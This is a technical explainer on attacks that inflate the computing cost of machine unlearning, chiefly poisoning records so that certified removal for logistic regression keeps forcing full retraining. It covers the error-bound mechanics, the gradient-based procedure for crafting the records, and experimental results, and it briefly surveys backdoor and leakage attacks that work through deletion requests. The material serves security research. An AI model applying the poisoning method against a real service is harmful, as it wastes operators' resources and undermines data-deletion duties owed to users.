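# Attacks that raise the computing cost of machine unlearning

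## Why deleting data from a model costs computation, and how a requester can raise the cost

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training records no longer influence it. This is harder than deleting a file because a model is a large set of numerical parameters that training adjusts for record after record, so no parameter corresponds to a single record. Deleting a customer's row from the database does not change the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Machine Unlearning*, call such deletion "relatively meaningless" for deep learning models, which still carry patterns from the deleted row.

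Most of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people require an organisation to erase their data. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as a sign that this duty can extend to trained models. Operators also have their own reasons to delete data, and *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions copyrighted material and records that turn out to be wrong or out of date. *Hard to Forget* also introduced the slow-down attack, which aims to raise the computing cost of unlearning, whatever happens to the model's accuracy.

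The simplest way to delete data from a model is full retraining, which means discarding the model and training again from the start on the remaining records. This works, but Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep learning model can take up to several weeks and, in some cases, cost millions of dollars. That is a lot to spend on deleting one user's data. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result, or nearly the same, with much less computation.

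Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as one produced by full retraining. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, such as random starting values, so two retrainings on the same records give slightly different models. Exact methods usually save computation by organising the original training so that a deletion affects only part of it. Sharded training, for example, splits the records among separate sub-models.

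*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) defines a looser standard, certified removal, which allows an approximate update if there is a proven bound on how far its result differs from that of full retraining. For any set of possible models, the probability of producing a model in that set may differ between the two procedures by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the operator. With ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. A weaker version adds a small allowance δ for cases where the bound fails.

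Updated parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was used in training, so closeness is not a sufficient standard. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training record has its own feature, and training gives a feature a non-zero weight only if its record was present. An update that shrinks the weight almost to zero produces parameters very close to the retrained ones, but the remaining non-zero weight shows that the record was there. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) describe near-identity with the retrained model as the field's "gold standard" and argue that its strictness has made efficient algorithms hard to develop.

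### The average cost of a request

Several unlearning methods run at two speeds. Most requests go through a fast update, and now and then the fast update is not good enough and the operator has to retrain. The average cost of a request is then:

average cost per request = cost of a fast update + (share of requests that trigger retraining × cost of retraining)

The operator has to compute the fast update before finding out whether it is good enough, so a request that ends in retraining requires the computation for both. In certified removal, the operator checks whether a running bound on the accumulated error exceeds what the random noise can hide, and retrains if it does.

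How much computation a requester can add depends on how much slower full retraining is than a fast update. Marchant and colleagues, citing measurements by Guo and colleagues, say it is three orders of magnitude slower. They also report that a model can go through up to 10,000 fast updates before it needs retraining, with a small loss of accuracy. Both figures are based on the assumption that users send ordinary data and ordinary requests.

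Suppose a company's fast update takes one minute of machine time and full retraining takes 1,000 minutes. The company receives 10,000 deletion requests a year, and 10 of them (0.1%) trigger retraining. Over the year, fast updates take 10,000 minutes and retraining takes another 10,000. The total is about two weeks of machine time, an average of two minutes per request.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests come from an attacker who has arranged for every one of them to trigger retraining, while the honest requests still trigger 10. The share of requests that trigger retraining rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Total computing time rises to 120,000 minutes, or about twelve weeks, and the average per request rises from two minutes to twelve. The attacker's requests, 1% of the total, account for roughly 83% of that time. Making the fast update twice as fast would only reduce the average from 12 minutes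 to 11.5.

| Share of requests that trigger retraining | Average cost per request (minutes) | Part of the cost due to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50% |
| 1.1% | 12 | 92% |
| 10% | 101 | 99% |
| 100% | 1,001 | 99.9% |

The last row also shows the most this kind of attack can do, which is cancel the saving from unlearning. If every request triggers retraining, the operator runs a full retraining each time plus a wasted fast update, which is barely worse than having no unlearning method. This is a nuisance for an operator who always had the capacity to retrain on every request, but a much larger problem for one who promised prompt deletion based on a two-minute average.

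### Which methods an attacker can slow down

An attacker can raise that share only if the unlearning method's running time depends on what the records contain, not only on how many there are. This is true of certified removal for logistic regression, a standard linear model for classification, because deleting an unusual record leaves a larger error and brings retraining closer. Marchant and colleagues judge that the unlearning method Ginart and colleagues designed for k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups around central points, is also vulnerable, though they expect crafting the records to be harder there.

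Other methods need the same amount of computation whichever record is deleted. Linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models can all be updated in closed form, with a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. A nearest-neighbour model stores its records, so removing one means deleting it from the store. Marchant and colleagues count all of these as immune to their attack.

Even similar models can differ in whether crafted records can force retraining. Guo and colleagues use the same fast update for least-squares regression and logistic regression: a single Newton step, which is a correction computed from the slope and curvature of the training loss. In least-squares regression, the curvature doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the step produces exactly the model that retraining would, leaving no error. In logistic regression it does, so each step is slightly off and the errors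 add up. An operator who chooses between the two for accuracy is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether to be exposed to this attack.

Some unlearning methods for deep neural networks run for a preset number of steps, which makes their computing cost predictable. Marchant and colleagues point out that crafted records might still do damage by leaving the data incompletely erased or the model in an unpredictable state.

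A requester can also increase the operator's computation by sending many deletion requests. The fast update, a Newton step, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of features, and the operator must repeat it for each separate request, whatever the records contain. Some methods use fast updates until accumulated error forces them to retrain the model. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case error of these methods grows in proportion to the number of removals, so even ordinary deletions bring the next retraining closer. The number of requests also limits the benefit of sharded training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which proposed the method, reports that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards.

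### Denial of service through costly inputs

Security researchers have long known of this weakness. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users, most crudely by flooding it with traffic. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes a method that needs far less traffic. It involves hash tables, a common data structure that stores each item in one of many buckets and computes the bucket from the item itself. Adding n items takes time proportional to n when they spread evenly across the buckets, but if they all land in one bucket, the computer may have to search the whole bucket at each insertion, and the total time grows with n².

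Random items almost never collide like that, so programmers had been content with the average case. But an attacker can choose items that do collide. Crosby and Wallach used about an hour of processor time to find text strings that collide in two versions of the programming language Perl. When they tested one version, the strings aimed at it took almost two hours to load, compared with about 2 seconds for the strings aimed at the other version. The difference is three orders of magnitude, the same as the reported gap between a fast update and full retraining.

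They also say the attacker needs a predictable hash function, the ability to supply its inputs, and a way to get enough of those inputs to the victim. An unlearning service can meet similar conditions. Its algorithm may well be published, its users supply the training records, and the law requires it to consider their deletion requests.

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest precedent within machine learning. Its crafted inputs made a model use 10 to 200 times as much energy to answer.

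Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a single request of normal size and harmless appearance can trigger a disproportionate amount of work, so it can pass filters that count requests or measure their size. They also caution that whether the extra work causes an outage depends on conditions such as how much spare capacity the system has and whether the work piles up in a queue or takes machines away from other tasks. This applies to unlearning too, since an operator who retrains overnight on idle machines may get a bigger bill but no outage.

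### Three levers, and what the attacker has to know

An attacker can raise the cost of unlearning in three ways, alone or in combination.

**Altering records before training.** The attacker contributes data they have altered slightly so that removing it will take a lot of computation, waits for the operator to train on it, and then requests its deletion. Marchant and colleagues' attack works this way. The attacker can contribute more data by opening fake accounts.

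**Choosing which records to delete.** An attacker can use genuine data and request deletion of the records that take the most computation to remove. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), which is mainly about such attackers, measures their strength partly by the fraction of records they can choose to have removed. It also notes that in large systems their requests will be mixed with those of regular users. This mixing does little to limit the extra computation, as the example above with 1% hostile requests shows.

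A requester can increase the computation by sending many deletion requests. This requires no knowledge of how the model works, only enough records or accounts to make requests about. *FedUP* (2025) describes a variant in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. Malicious participants repeatedly trigger unlearning so that training never settles.

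How well an attacker can use the first two levers depends on what they know. A white-box attacker sees the model and the other users' data. In Marchant and colleagues' version, the attacker sees everything except the random noise added during training. A grey-box attacker knows the type of model and has similar data from elsewhere, but sees neither the trained model nor the other users' records. Marchant and colleagues concede that the white-box case may be too pessimistic and use it to study the worst case. For a public service the grey-box case seems more realistic, so it matters a lot whether an attack developed on substitute data still works on the real model. Liu and colleagues use "grey-box" more loosely, for any attacker with partial knowledge, so results with that label are not always comparable.

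### Other attacks that use deletion requests

Most research on hostile deletion requests does not examine how they increase computation. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) groups the attacks it reviews into backdoors, manipulation of the model's behaviour, and leaks of private data. The survey by Liu and colleagues puts the slow-down attack under "other vulnerabilities", and its summary table lists no defence against it.

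Attacks on accuracy use deletion requests to make the model perform worse. Liu and colleagues describe requests that shift the boundary between classes towards the remaining data, so that the model misclassifies more of it. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that selects influential training records whose removal leads a reasoning model to give wrong answers with plausible-looking reasoning.

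A backdoor is a hidden flaw in a model that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The attacker contributes poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model appears normal. The attacker then activates the backdoor by requesting deletion of the cancelling records. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) does this with requests to delete only legitimate data, so a filter for suspicious requests has little to catch.

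Leakage attacks use deletions to get information about the data. A person who can compare the model before and after a deletion may learn whether a given record was removed, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that attackers can delete their own records to learn about other people's.

All of these change what the model does or reveals, but a slow-down attack can leave the model correct, private and properly unlearned while increasing the computation needed for retraining. An operator who watches only accuracy would not notice it. The terminology doesn't make this distinction clear, since papers on data poisoning often use "availability attack" for an attack that lowers accuracy. *FIT to Forget* (2026) likens a burst of deletion requests sent to a language model to a "denial-of-service" attack, but the damage it describes is the model forgetting far more than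 anyone asked, and it makes no claim about how much computation the operator uses.

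## Poisoned records that force full retraining: how the attack works

Marchant and colleagues aimed their slow-down attack at the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues, who had tested it on real data, unlike the designers of competing certified methods. The attacker's records make the method's running bound on error rise faster, so the operator has to retrain sooner.

### Training with added noise

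The method is for linear models, which score a record by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Let x be a record's features (a list of d numbers), y its label (+1 or −1 when there are two classes) and θ the list of weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

R(θ; D) = Σ [ ℓ(θ·x, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² ], summed over every record (x, y) in the training set D

Here θ·x is the score and ℓ is the loss, which is small when the score agrees with the label. In logistic regression, ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The regularisation strength λ sets the penalty on large weights, and a higher λ reduces how far any single record can shift the weights.

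Before training, the operator draws a list b of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The operator then adds b·θ to the usual loss, so training minimises R(θ; D) + b·θ. The extra term tilts the loss in a random direction, so the trained weights differ slightly from those the data alone would produce. The operator keeps b secret, even from the white-box attacker.

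### The fast update

At the trained weights, the gradient (the slope of the training loss) is zero, because training has reached the minimum. If the operator takes out a set of records D′, their share of the slope disappears and the remaining records pull the weights towards a new minimum. The fast update estimates where that minimum is:

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇R(θ; D′)

Δθ is the change in the weights, and ∇R(θ; D′) is the gradient of the loss on the deleted records, which measures how sharply that loss changes as the weights change. H is the Hessian, a d × d matrix of second derivatives that measures how tightly the remaining data constrains the weights in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, makes the change larger in directions that the remaining data constrains less. Apart from its sign, the result is the influence function from statistics, which estimates how much a record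 has affected the fitted weights.

Guo and colleagues measured how much time removal saves compared with retraining. On images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a removal took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6 seconds. The times were 0.07 and 61.5 seconds for film reviews, and 0.48 and 124 seconds for photographs of scenes. Retraining was between about 260 and 880 times slower in these three cases, so the "three orders of magnitude" that Marchant and colleagues cite slightly overstates the difference. In a fourth case, retraining included a neural network and took 1.5 hours, about 20,000 times longer than the 0.27 seconds for a removal.

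### Why noise can hide only a limited error

In logistic regression, the fast update slightly misses the new minimum, so the slope of the loss on the remaining records is not quite zero. This leftover slope is the gradient residual, and its length is the gradient residual norm. Guo and colleagues point out that even a small residual can reveal a deleted record, because the residual's direction may carry information about it.

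The noise hides the residual by making a fast update look like full retraining. Suppose the operator trained with noise b and the fast update leaves a residual u. The same weights would have been the exact minimum if the noise had been b − u, so someone inspecting them can't tell whether they come from a fast update with noise b or from full retraining with noise b − u. If u is short compared with the spread of the noise, the two noise values are almost equally likely, and certified removal holds. If u is long, one value can be much more likely than the other, and someone inspecting the weights may be able to tell that a deletion took place.

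The longest residual that the noise can cover is

trigger = σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

Here ε and δ are the two numbers in the certified removal guarantee. Marchant and colleagues use σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 by default, which makes the square root about 4.39 and the trigger about 2.28. Either reducing σ to 1 or tightening ε to 0.1 cuts the trigger to 0.228. Tightening δ to one in a million instead lowers it only to about 1.88. An operator can raise the trigger by adding noise, but beyond a point the noise makes the model less accurate.

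### The running bound

The proof requires a limit on the residual that does not depend on the secret noise. For this reason the operator does not simply measure the residual, and instead keeps an upper bound on its norm, called β. It is zero after training, and every deletion adds

γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

X is the matrix of the remaining records' features, with one row per record. ‖X‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which multiplying by X can lengthen a vector. ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the weight update. XΔθ is the vector of changes that the update makes to the remaining records' scores, and ‖XΔθ‖ is its length. The constant γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change as a score changes, and is 1/4 for logistic regression.

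The formula comes from the fast update's only error, which is treating the curvature of the loss as constant along the whole step. The true residual equals the change in curvature during the step multiplied by the step. If a record's features have length 1 or less, the curvature of its loss changes by at most γ‖Δθ‖. The two factors containing X extend this limit from single records to the whole training set. For least-squares regression, γ is zero, so β never rises.

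‖Δθ‖ and ‖XΔθ‖ both grow in proportion to the length of the update, so doubling that length quadruples the amount added to β, which helps the attacker.

Guo and colleagues prove that the residual after several deletions is never longer than the sum of the limits for each one, so fast updates can only raise β. When a deletion takes β past the trigger, the operator discards the fast update and retrains on the remaining records with fresh noise. Retraining ends at an exact minimum, where the residual is zero, so β returns to zero. The operator could avoid retraining only by weakening the promise already made to users, with a larger ε or δ.

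When the bound crosses the trigger, the proof no longer covers the model, but this doesn't mean that the model has leaked anything. In the MNIST experiments of Guo and colleagues, the true residual norm was far below the bound. An operator may therefore retrain a model that didn't need it, and an attacker only has to inflate the bound, regardless of the actual error.

Charging every deletion the same flat amount would take this power away from the attacker. Guo and colleagues prove a flat limit that holds for any record:

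4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is the steepest slope that a single record's loss can have (1 for logistic regression) and n is the number of records. With 60,000 records and λ = 0.001, the fixed bound for each deletion is about 16.7, more than seven times the retraining threshold of 2.28, so every deletion would force retraining. Guo and colleagues found the fixed bound to be several orders of magnitude higher than the one calculated from the data. The method is therefore fast only because it calculates a separate bound for each record, which also makes it possible to craft a record with a large bound.

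### What makes a record expensive to delete

Even without poisoning, some records are harder to remove than others. Guo and colleagues sorted handwritten 3s and 8s by the length of the update needed to remove them. Oddly shaped digits needed the longest updates, and typical ones needed the shortest. The researchers suggest that the model memorises the details of unusual records, which makes their effect harder to undo.

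In logistic regression, leaving aside the regularisation term, a record with features of length 1 contributes a gradient of length 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the record's correct label. The gradient's length is 0.1 for a record with p = 90% and 0.9 for one with p = 10%. If both gradients point in the same direction and the other records give the loss the same curvature, deleting the second record requires an update nine times as long as deleting the first and adds 81 times as much to β.

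An attacker therefore wants records that the model gets badly wrong and that pull it in a direction the other records barely constrain. Very large feature values won't work, because the bound requires feature vectors of length 1 or less, and in the experiments the operator rescales every record to length 1.

### A worked example of the error budget

If deleting an ordinary record adds 0.025 to β, the operator can make 91 fast updates, which bring β to 2.275. The 92nd request would push β past the trigger of 2.28, so it forces retraining. If deleting a poisoned record adds 0.25, the operator can make only nine fast updates before the tenth request forces retraining.

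| Added to β by each deletion | Fast updates before retraining | Share of requests that trigger retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (ordinary) | 91 | 1.1% |
| 0.25 (poisoned) | 9 | 10% |
| 2.5 (heavily poisoned) | 0 | 100% |

The amount an update adds grows with the square of its length, so a poisoned record's update needs to be only about 3.2 times as long as an ordinary one to add ten times as much. In experiments by Marchant and colleagues, the attack cut the number of fast updates before the first retraining by 67 to 94%, depending on the dataset.

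Deletion requests from honest users and attackers count toward the same budget. If 80 ordinary deletions have already brought β to 2.0, two poisoned ones bring it to 2.5 and force retraining. The attacker doesn't need to time the poisoned requests. If they arrive early, they use up most of the budget, and an honest user's later request may exceed the limit. An operator who looks only at which request triggered the retraining would then blame the honest user.

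The damage also depends on the share of requests that are poisoned. If 10 of 100 requests are poisoned, the 90 ordinary ones add 2.25 to β and the 10 poisoned ones add 2.5. The total of 4.75 is enough for about two retrainings, whereas 100 ordinary requests would have caused about one. For every hostile request to trigger retraining by itself, as in the earlier example of 100 hostile requests among 10,000, each poisoned record must use up the whole budget. Each record also works only once, because the operator deletes it when fulfilling the request, so a long attack needs many of them.

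### Choosing the poisoned records

Marchant and colleagues assume that the operator has no specific defence against slow-down attacks but checks that values are valid (for example, that pixels are within the normal range) and sometimes has people look through the data. The attacker therefore has to keep the changes small.

Let P be the poisoned records. The attacker's problem is then:

choose P to maximise C(model, P), where

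- model = the expected result of training on P together with everyone else's clean records
- every record in P stays within the limits on alteration

C is the amount of computation needed to delete P from the model. The attacker's problem is bilevel, or two-level, because it contains another optimisation, the operator's training. Changing a poisoned record also changes the model that the operator will train, which in turn affects how much computation it takes to delete that record. For example, if the model gets a record wrong, training on that record adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller, and deleting the record then takes a little less computation. The formula uses the expected model because the attacker doesn't know the noise b.

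The problem can't be solved exactly in general, so Marchant and colleagues simplify it. Since the noise averages to zero, they replace the expected model with the one that training without noise would produce. They also start from genuine records and change only the features. An altered picture of a 3 is still labeled "3", so a person checking labels has nothing to correct.

They then use projected gradient descent, a standard method for improving a solution in small steps while keeping it within fixed limits:

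1. Start with the genuine records.
2. Calculate how the deletion cost would change if each feature of each record changed slightly.
3. Move the features in the direction that raises the cost. The first step tried has size d/10, and the attacker halves it until the cost rises by enough to justify the move.
4. If the altered records are now outside the limits, replace them with the nearest ones inside.
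5. Repeat. Marchant and colleagues report good solutions after as few as ten rounds.

The second step is the hard one because the cost depends on the trained weights, and tracing each pixel's effect through up to 1,000 training iterations would be slow. The attacker can instead use the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at the trained weights and must still be zero after a pixel changes and the model is refitted. This condition determines how the weights respond, so the attacker can solve for their response directly.

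The procedure finds a local optimum, meaning a set of records that small changes can't improve. A better set may exist, so experiments with this method don't establish the most damage an attacker could do.

### How small the alterations are

In the experiments, every value in a record must stay within its valid range, which for a pixel is 0 to 1. By default, the changes to a record may also total at most d/20, where d is the number of values in the record. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the changes may total at most 39.2, enough to turn 39 black pixels white or to change every pixel by 0.05. Marchant and colleagues also test a limit on how much any single pixel may change.

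Marchant and colleagues call the alterations "imperceptible" on their conference poster. This seems too strong for the default limit, since 39 flipped pixels in a 28 × 28 image could be easy to see. In the paper, they acknowledge that other researchers have criticised such limits for not reflecting what people notice, and they suggest that an attacker could use better ones.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can edit the features directly, which is reasonable when the features are pixels. But the figure of 10,000 fast updates before retraining, which makes certified removal look attractive, comes from a different kind of system. Guo and colleagues obtained it by passing photographs through a large neural network trained on public images and fitting a linear model to the network's output. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. An attacker would then have to find a photograph that the network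 turns into the desired features. That may well be possible, but Marchant and colleagues tested only models trained directly on pixels or on processed sensor signals.

### Three ways to measure the cost

A fast update takes so much less computation than retraining that the attacker can ignore the update's share and try only to raise β. Marchant and colleagues give three quantities for the attacker to maximise, each easier to compute than the one above it in the table.

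| Cost function | Quantity maximised | What it leaves out of the operator's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bound | ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖ | Only the constant γ |
| Influence norm | ‖Δθ‖ | The remaining records' features and changes in score |
| Gradient norm | ‖∇R(θ; P)‖ | The curvature H as well |

The residual bound is the amount the operator adds to β, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which records are best. The formula assumes that the operator deletes all the poisoned records at once, although in the experiments the attacker asks for their deletion one at a time. The amount of computation the formula requires grows with the number of records in X, which could be very large.

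The influence norm avoids X by measuring only how far the deletion would move the weights. It comes from a looser bound on the residual, which replaces the last two factors of the exact formula with the squared length of the update. Marchant and colleagues therefore expected it to produce somewhat weaker attacks.

The gradient norm measures only how hard the poisoned records pull on the weights. It works as a substitute for the length of the update because that length can't exceed the gradient norm divided by λ(|D| − 1), where |D| is the number of training records. But it ignores how firmly the other records hold the weights in place. Suppose one poisoned image pulls on the weight of a central pixel that thousands of other images use, and another pulls equally hard on the weight of a corner pixel that is nearly always blank. Both images have the same gradient norm, but the second needs a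 much longer update because little besides the regularisation holds the corner pixel's weight in place.

### Treating the model as fixed

All three quantities depend on the trained weights, so in principle the attacker has to refit the model each time a poisoned record changes. Marchant and colleagues' shortcut is to fit the model once, on the clean records alone, and proceed as if the poisoned records had no effect on it. This turns the two-level optimization problem into a single-level one in which the weights are constants.

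They call this assumption "dubious", since a model that took nothing from the poisoned records would have nothing to unlearn. It is tolerable as an approximation because the poisoned records made up less than 1% of the training set in every experiment. The shortcut probably makes the attacker too optimistic about each record, because it ignores that training reduces the model's error on that record. Most of the experiments combine this shortcut with the influence norm. A grey-box attacker makes the same calculations on substitute data, then contributes the resulting records to the real training set.

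### Which other methods are exposed

Marchant and colleagues consider the closed-form updates immune. They also consider two methods for deep networks by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto immune because these run for a preset number of iterations, but neither method guarantees that the data is gone.

The k-means method regarded as vulnerable comes from *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), which gives two algorithms that made deletion over 100 times more efficient on average across six datasets. An attacker can't use gradient descent on the deletion cost because it is not differentiable. A small change to a record usually leaves it in the same cluster, but at some point suddenly moves it to another, and the cost can jump in the same way. This doesn't protect the operator from an attacker who searches by another method, such as trial and error.

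Marchant and colleagues expect their attack to extend most easily to two certified methods similar to Guo and colleagues' method, because both also adjust the existing weights to approximate the minimum of a strongly convex loss (one with a single minimum and at least a fixed amount of upward curvature everywhere). The published algorithms give reason to doubt this expectation.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) updates the model by running a small number of gradient descent steps from the current weights and then adding noise. Its basic algorithm for strongly convex losses runs the same number of steps for every request and never triggers retraining. The paper proves that its guarantee holds for arbitrarily long sequences of deletions and additions, even if an attacker chooses them. Under Marchant and colleagues' criterion, an algorithm with a preset number of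 iterations should be immune to the attack.

Its errors stay bounded because each round of gradient descent also shrinks the error left over from earlier rounds. Suppose a round reduces the distance to the minimum to a tenth, and a deletion can move the minimum by at most one unit. Starting from an exact minimum, the error after the first deletion is at most 0.1. The second deletion can raise the distance to 1.1, which the next round reduces to 0.11. After the third, the error is at most 0.111, and it stays below 0.112 however many deletions follow. In the method of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the error bound rises with every deletion until the operator retrains.

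In exchange for this predictability, every update takes several passes over the whole dataset, and the noise has to be large enough for the worst possible record, even if nobody submits one. Neel and colleagues also describe a variant for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Its number of iterations grows with the square of the number of requests so far, so the tenth request takes 100 times as many iterations as the first. Many requests would slow this variant down, but the choice of records would make no difference.

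The other method comes from *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021), which describes its deletion step as similar to the Newton update of Guo and colleagues. For n records with d features, an operator can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, even the worst possible choice of them, before the model's error on new data rises too far above the best achievable. With a million records and 10,000 features, that is roughly 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The definition therefore already covers hostile choices of records, but as a threat to accuracy rather than to computing cost. Since the guarantee depends on the number of deletions, an operator would have reason to retrain after a set number, whatever the records contained.

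Marchant and colleagues object that both methods rely on limits that ignore the data, and note that Guo and colleagues found such limits too loose in practice. The objection is fair. An operator who finds the noise or the permitted number of deletions unacceptable might calculate tighter limits from the actual records. The computation needed for a deletion would then depend on the records' contents again, which could expose these methods to the attack.

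Marchant and colleagues also wrote that certified unlearning for deep networks "remains elusive", and they wanted the attack tested on such methods if any appeared. Some have since been published, including *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, cited in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025), and *Rewind-to-Delete*, a certified method for non-convex losses, which deep networks have, cited in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026). To judge whether an attacker could slow either method, an operator would have to check whether the number of steps, or any decision to retrain, depends on what the deleted records contain.

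## Poisoned records that force full retraining: what the experiments found

Marchant and colleagues tested their attack on logistic regression models trained on four datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 of clothing in ten categories. Most of the tests use Binary-MNIST, which consists of the roughly 12,000 MNIST images of 3s and 8s. The fourth dataset contains processed motion-sensor signals, and each record has 561 numbers and a label for one of six human activities.

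In each white-box trial, the attacker replaced a few randomly selected training records with poisoned versions. The operator trained on the altered data, and the attacker then requested deletion of the poisoned records one by one. At the default settings (λ = 0.001 and σ = 10), the attacker poisoned 20 records each in Binary-MNIST and the sensor data, 40 in MNIST and 50 in Fashion-MNIST, all well under 1% of the training set. The researchers ran every simulation 100 times and reported averages.

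The experiments' main measure is the retrain interval, the number of deletion requests the operator handles with fast updates before the first full retraining.

| Dataset | Retrain interval, ordinary records | Retrain interval, poisoned records | Reduction | Accuracy without and with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 94% | 95.4%, 95.4% |
| Sensor data | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% | 83.8%, 83.6% |
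| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67% | 75.6%, 75.6% |

The accuracy figures are for the model as first trained, before any deletions.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that the attack may have worked better on Binary-MNIST than on MNIST because a single record has more influence on a model trained on less data. Dataset size can't explain the difference between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are the same size. They suggest that a limited amount of alteration may have less effect on Fashion-MNIST because brightness varies more across all the pixels in its images.

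### How much the attacker has to alter

The attack is much stronger when the attacker can concentrate the changes on a few pixels. On Binary-MNIST, the default limit on the total change lets the attacker cut the retrain interval from 131 to 8.15. If each pixel can instead change by at most 0.05, which allows the same maximum total, the interval falls only to 82.2. Marchant and colleagues explain that a limit on the total lets the attacker exploit the pixels whose weights are most sensitive.

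| Limit on alterations to each image | Retrain interval |
|---|---|
| No change | 131 |
| Total change of 3.92 | 72.3 |
| Total change of 39.2 (default) | 8.15 |
| Total change of 392 | 3.42 |
| Each pixel by 0.05 | 82.2 |
| Each pixel by 0.1 | 48.9 |
| Each pixel by 0.5 | 5.63 |
| Any valid image | 3.54 |

If the size of the change is not limited, the images are no longer recognisable as digits. A faint change spread over the whole image cuts the interval by 37%, and a total change equivalent to four flipped pixels cuts it by 45%. The 94% reduction requires more conspicuous changes, so staff who look at the images are more likely to catch the strong version of the attack than the weak one.

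### What the attacker needs to know and compute

The attack works about as well when the attacker can't see the operator's data. In the grey-box tests, the attacker made poisoned records from each dataset's test set, then added them to the operator's training set. The retrain interval was 19.0 on MNIST, compared with 18.5 for the white-box attacker. On Binary-MNIST it was 7.88, slightly better for the attacker than the white-box 8.15.

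This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need inside access. But the substitute data came from the same collection as the real data, so the two were about as similar as they could be. An attacker who had to gather substitute data from another source might do worse.

The attacker doesn't need much computing power either. On one graphics processor, the default method made 20 poisoned images in 8.72 seconds. It targets the length of the weight update and treats the model as fixed. A method that maximises the operator's full error bound and allows for the model's response to the poisoned records took 39.2 seconds and only lowered the interval from 8.15 to 6.96. The fastest method, which uses only the gradient, took 3.54 seconds but left the interval at 19.21.

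### What happens over 500 requests

The retrain interval stops at the first retraining, so it doesn't show whether the attack keeps working. Marchant and colleagues therefore ran a longer test with 500 poisoned records and 500 requests to delete them. They measured the retrain frequency, the share of requests that trigger full retraining.

On Binary-MNIST, the retraining frequency rose from 0.656% for ordinary records to 7.69% for poisoned ones, or from about three retrainings in 500 requests to about 38. With less noise and much weaker regularisation (σ = 1 and λ = 0.00001), it rose only from 21.7% to 27.4%, even though the retrain interval fell by 98%, from 3.58 to 0.07. Judging by the interval alone, one would conclude that the attack had made unlearning useless, but the frequency suggests that retraining was already common and the attack made it slightly more so.

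If every interval were like the first, the retraining frequency would be about 1/(interval + 1), since one retraining follows each run of fast updates. This formula is accurate for ordinary records. For example, an interval of 3.58 gives a frequency of 21.8%, and the measured frequency was 21.7%. For poisoned records, the measured frequency is always lower than the formula gives, and sometimes much lower.

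| Dataset and settings | Poisoned records in the interval test | Retrain interval | Frequency this implies | Frequency measured with 500 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, default | 50 | 38.9 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, default | 40 | 18.5 | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Sensor data, default | 20 | 8.95 | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Binary-MNIST, default | 20 | 8.15 | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Binary-MNIST, σ = 1, λ = 0.001 | 5 | 0.22 | 82% | 54% |
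| Binary-MNIST, σ = 1, λ = 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 38% |
| Binary-MNIST, σ = 1, λ = 0.00001 | 1 | 0.07 | 93% | 27% |

The largest gaps are in the tests where the interval came from a single poisoned record. A lone poisoned image can shift a weight that almost no other record constrains. With 500 poisoned images, about 4% of Binary-MNIST, the model learns to fit them, and each probably also constrains the weights that the others affect, so deleting one changes the model less. Weak regularisation makes this worse for the attacker because it lets the model fit unusual records more easily.

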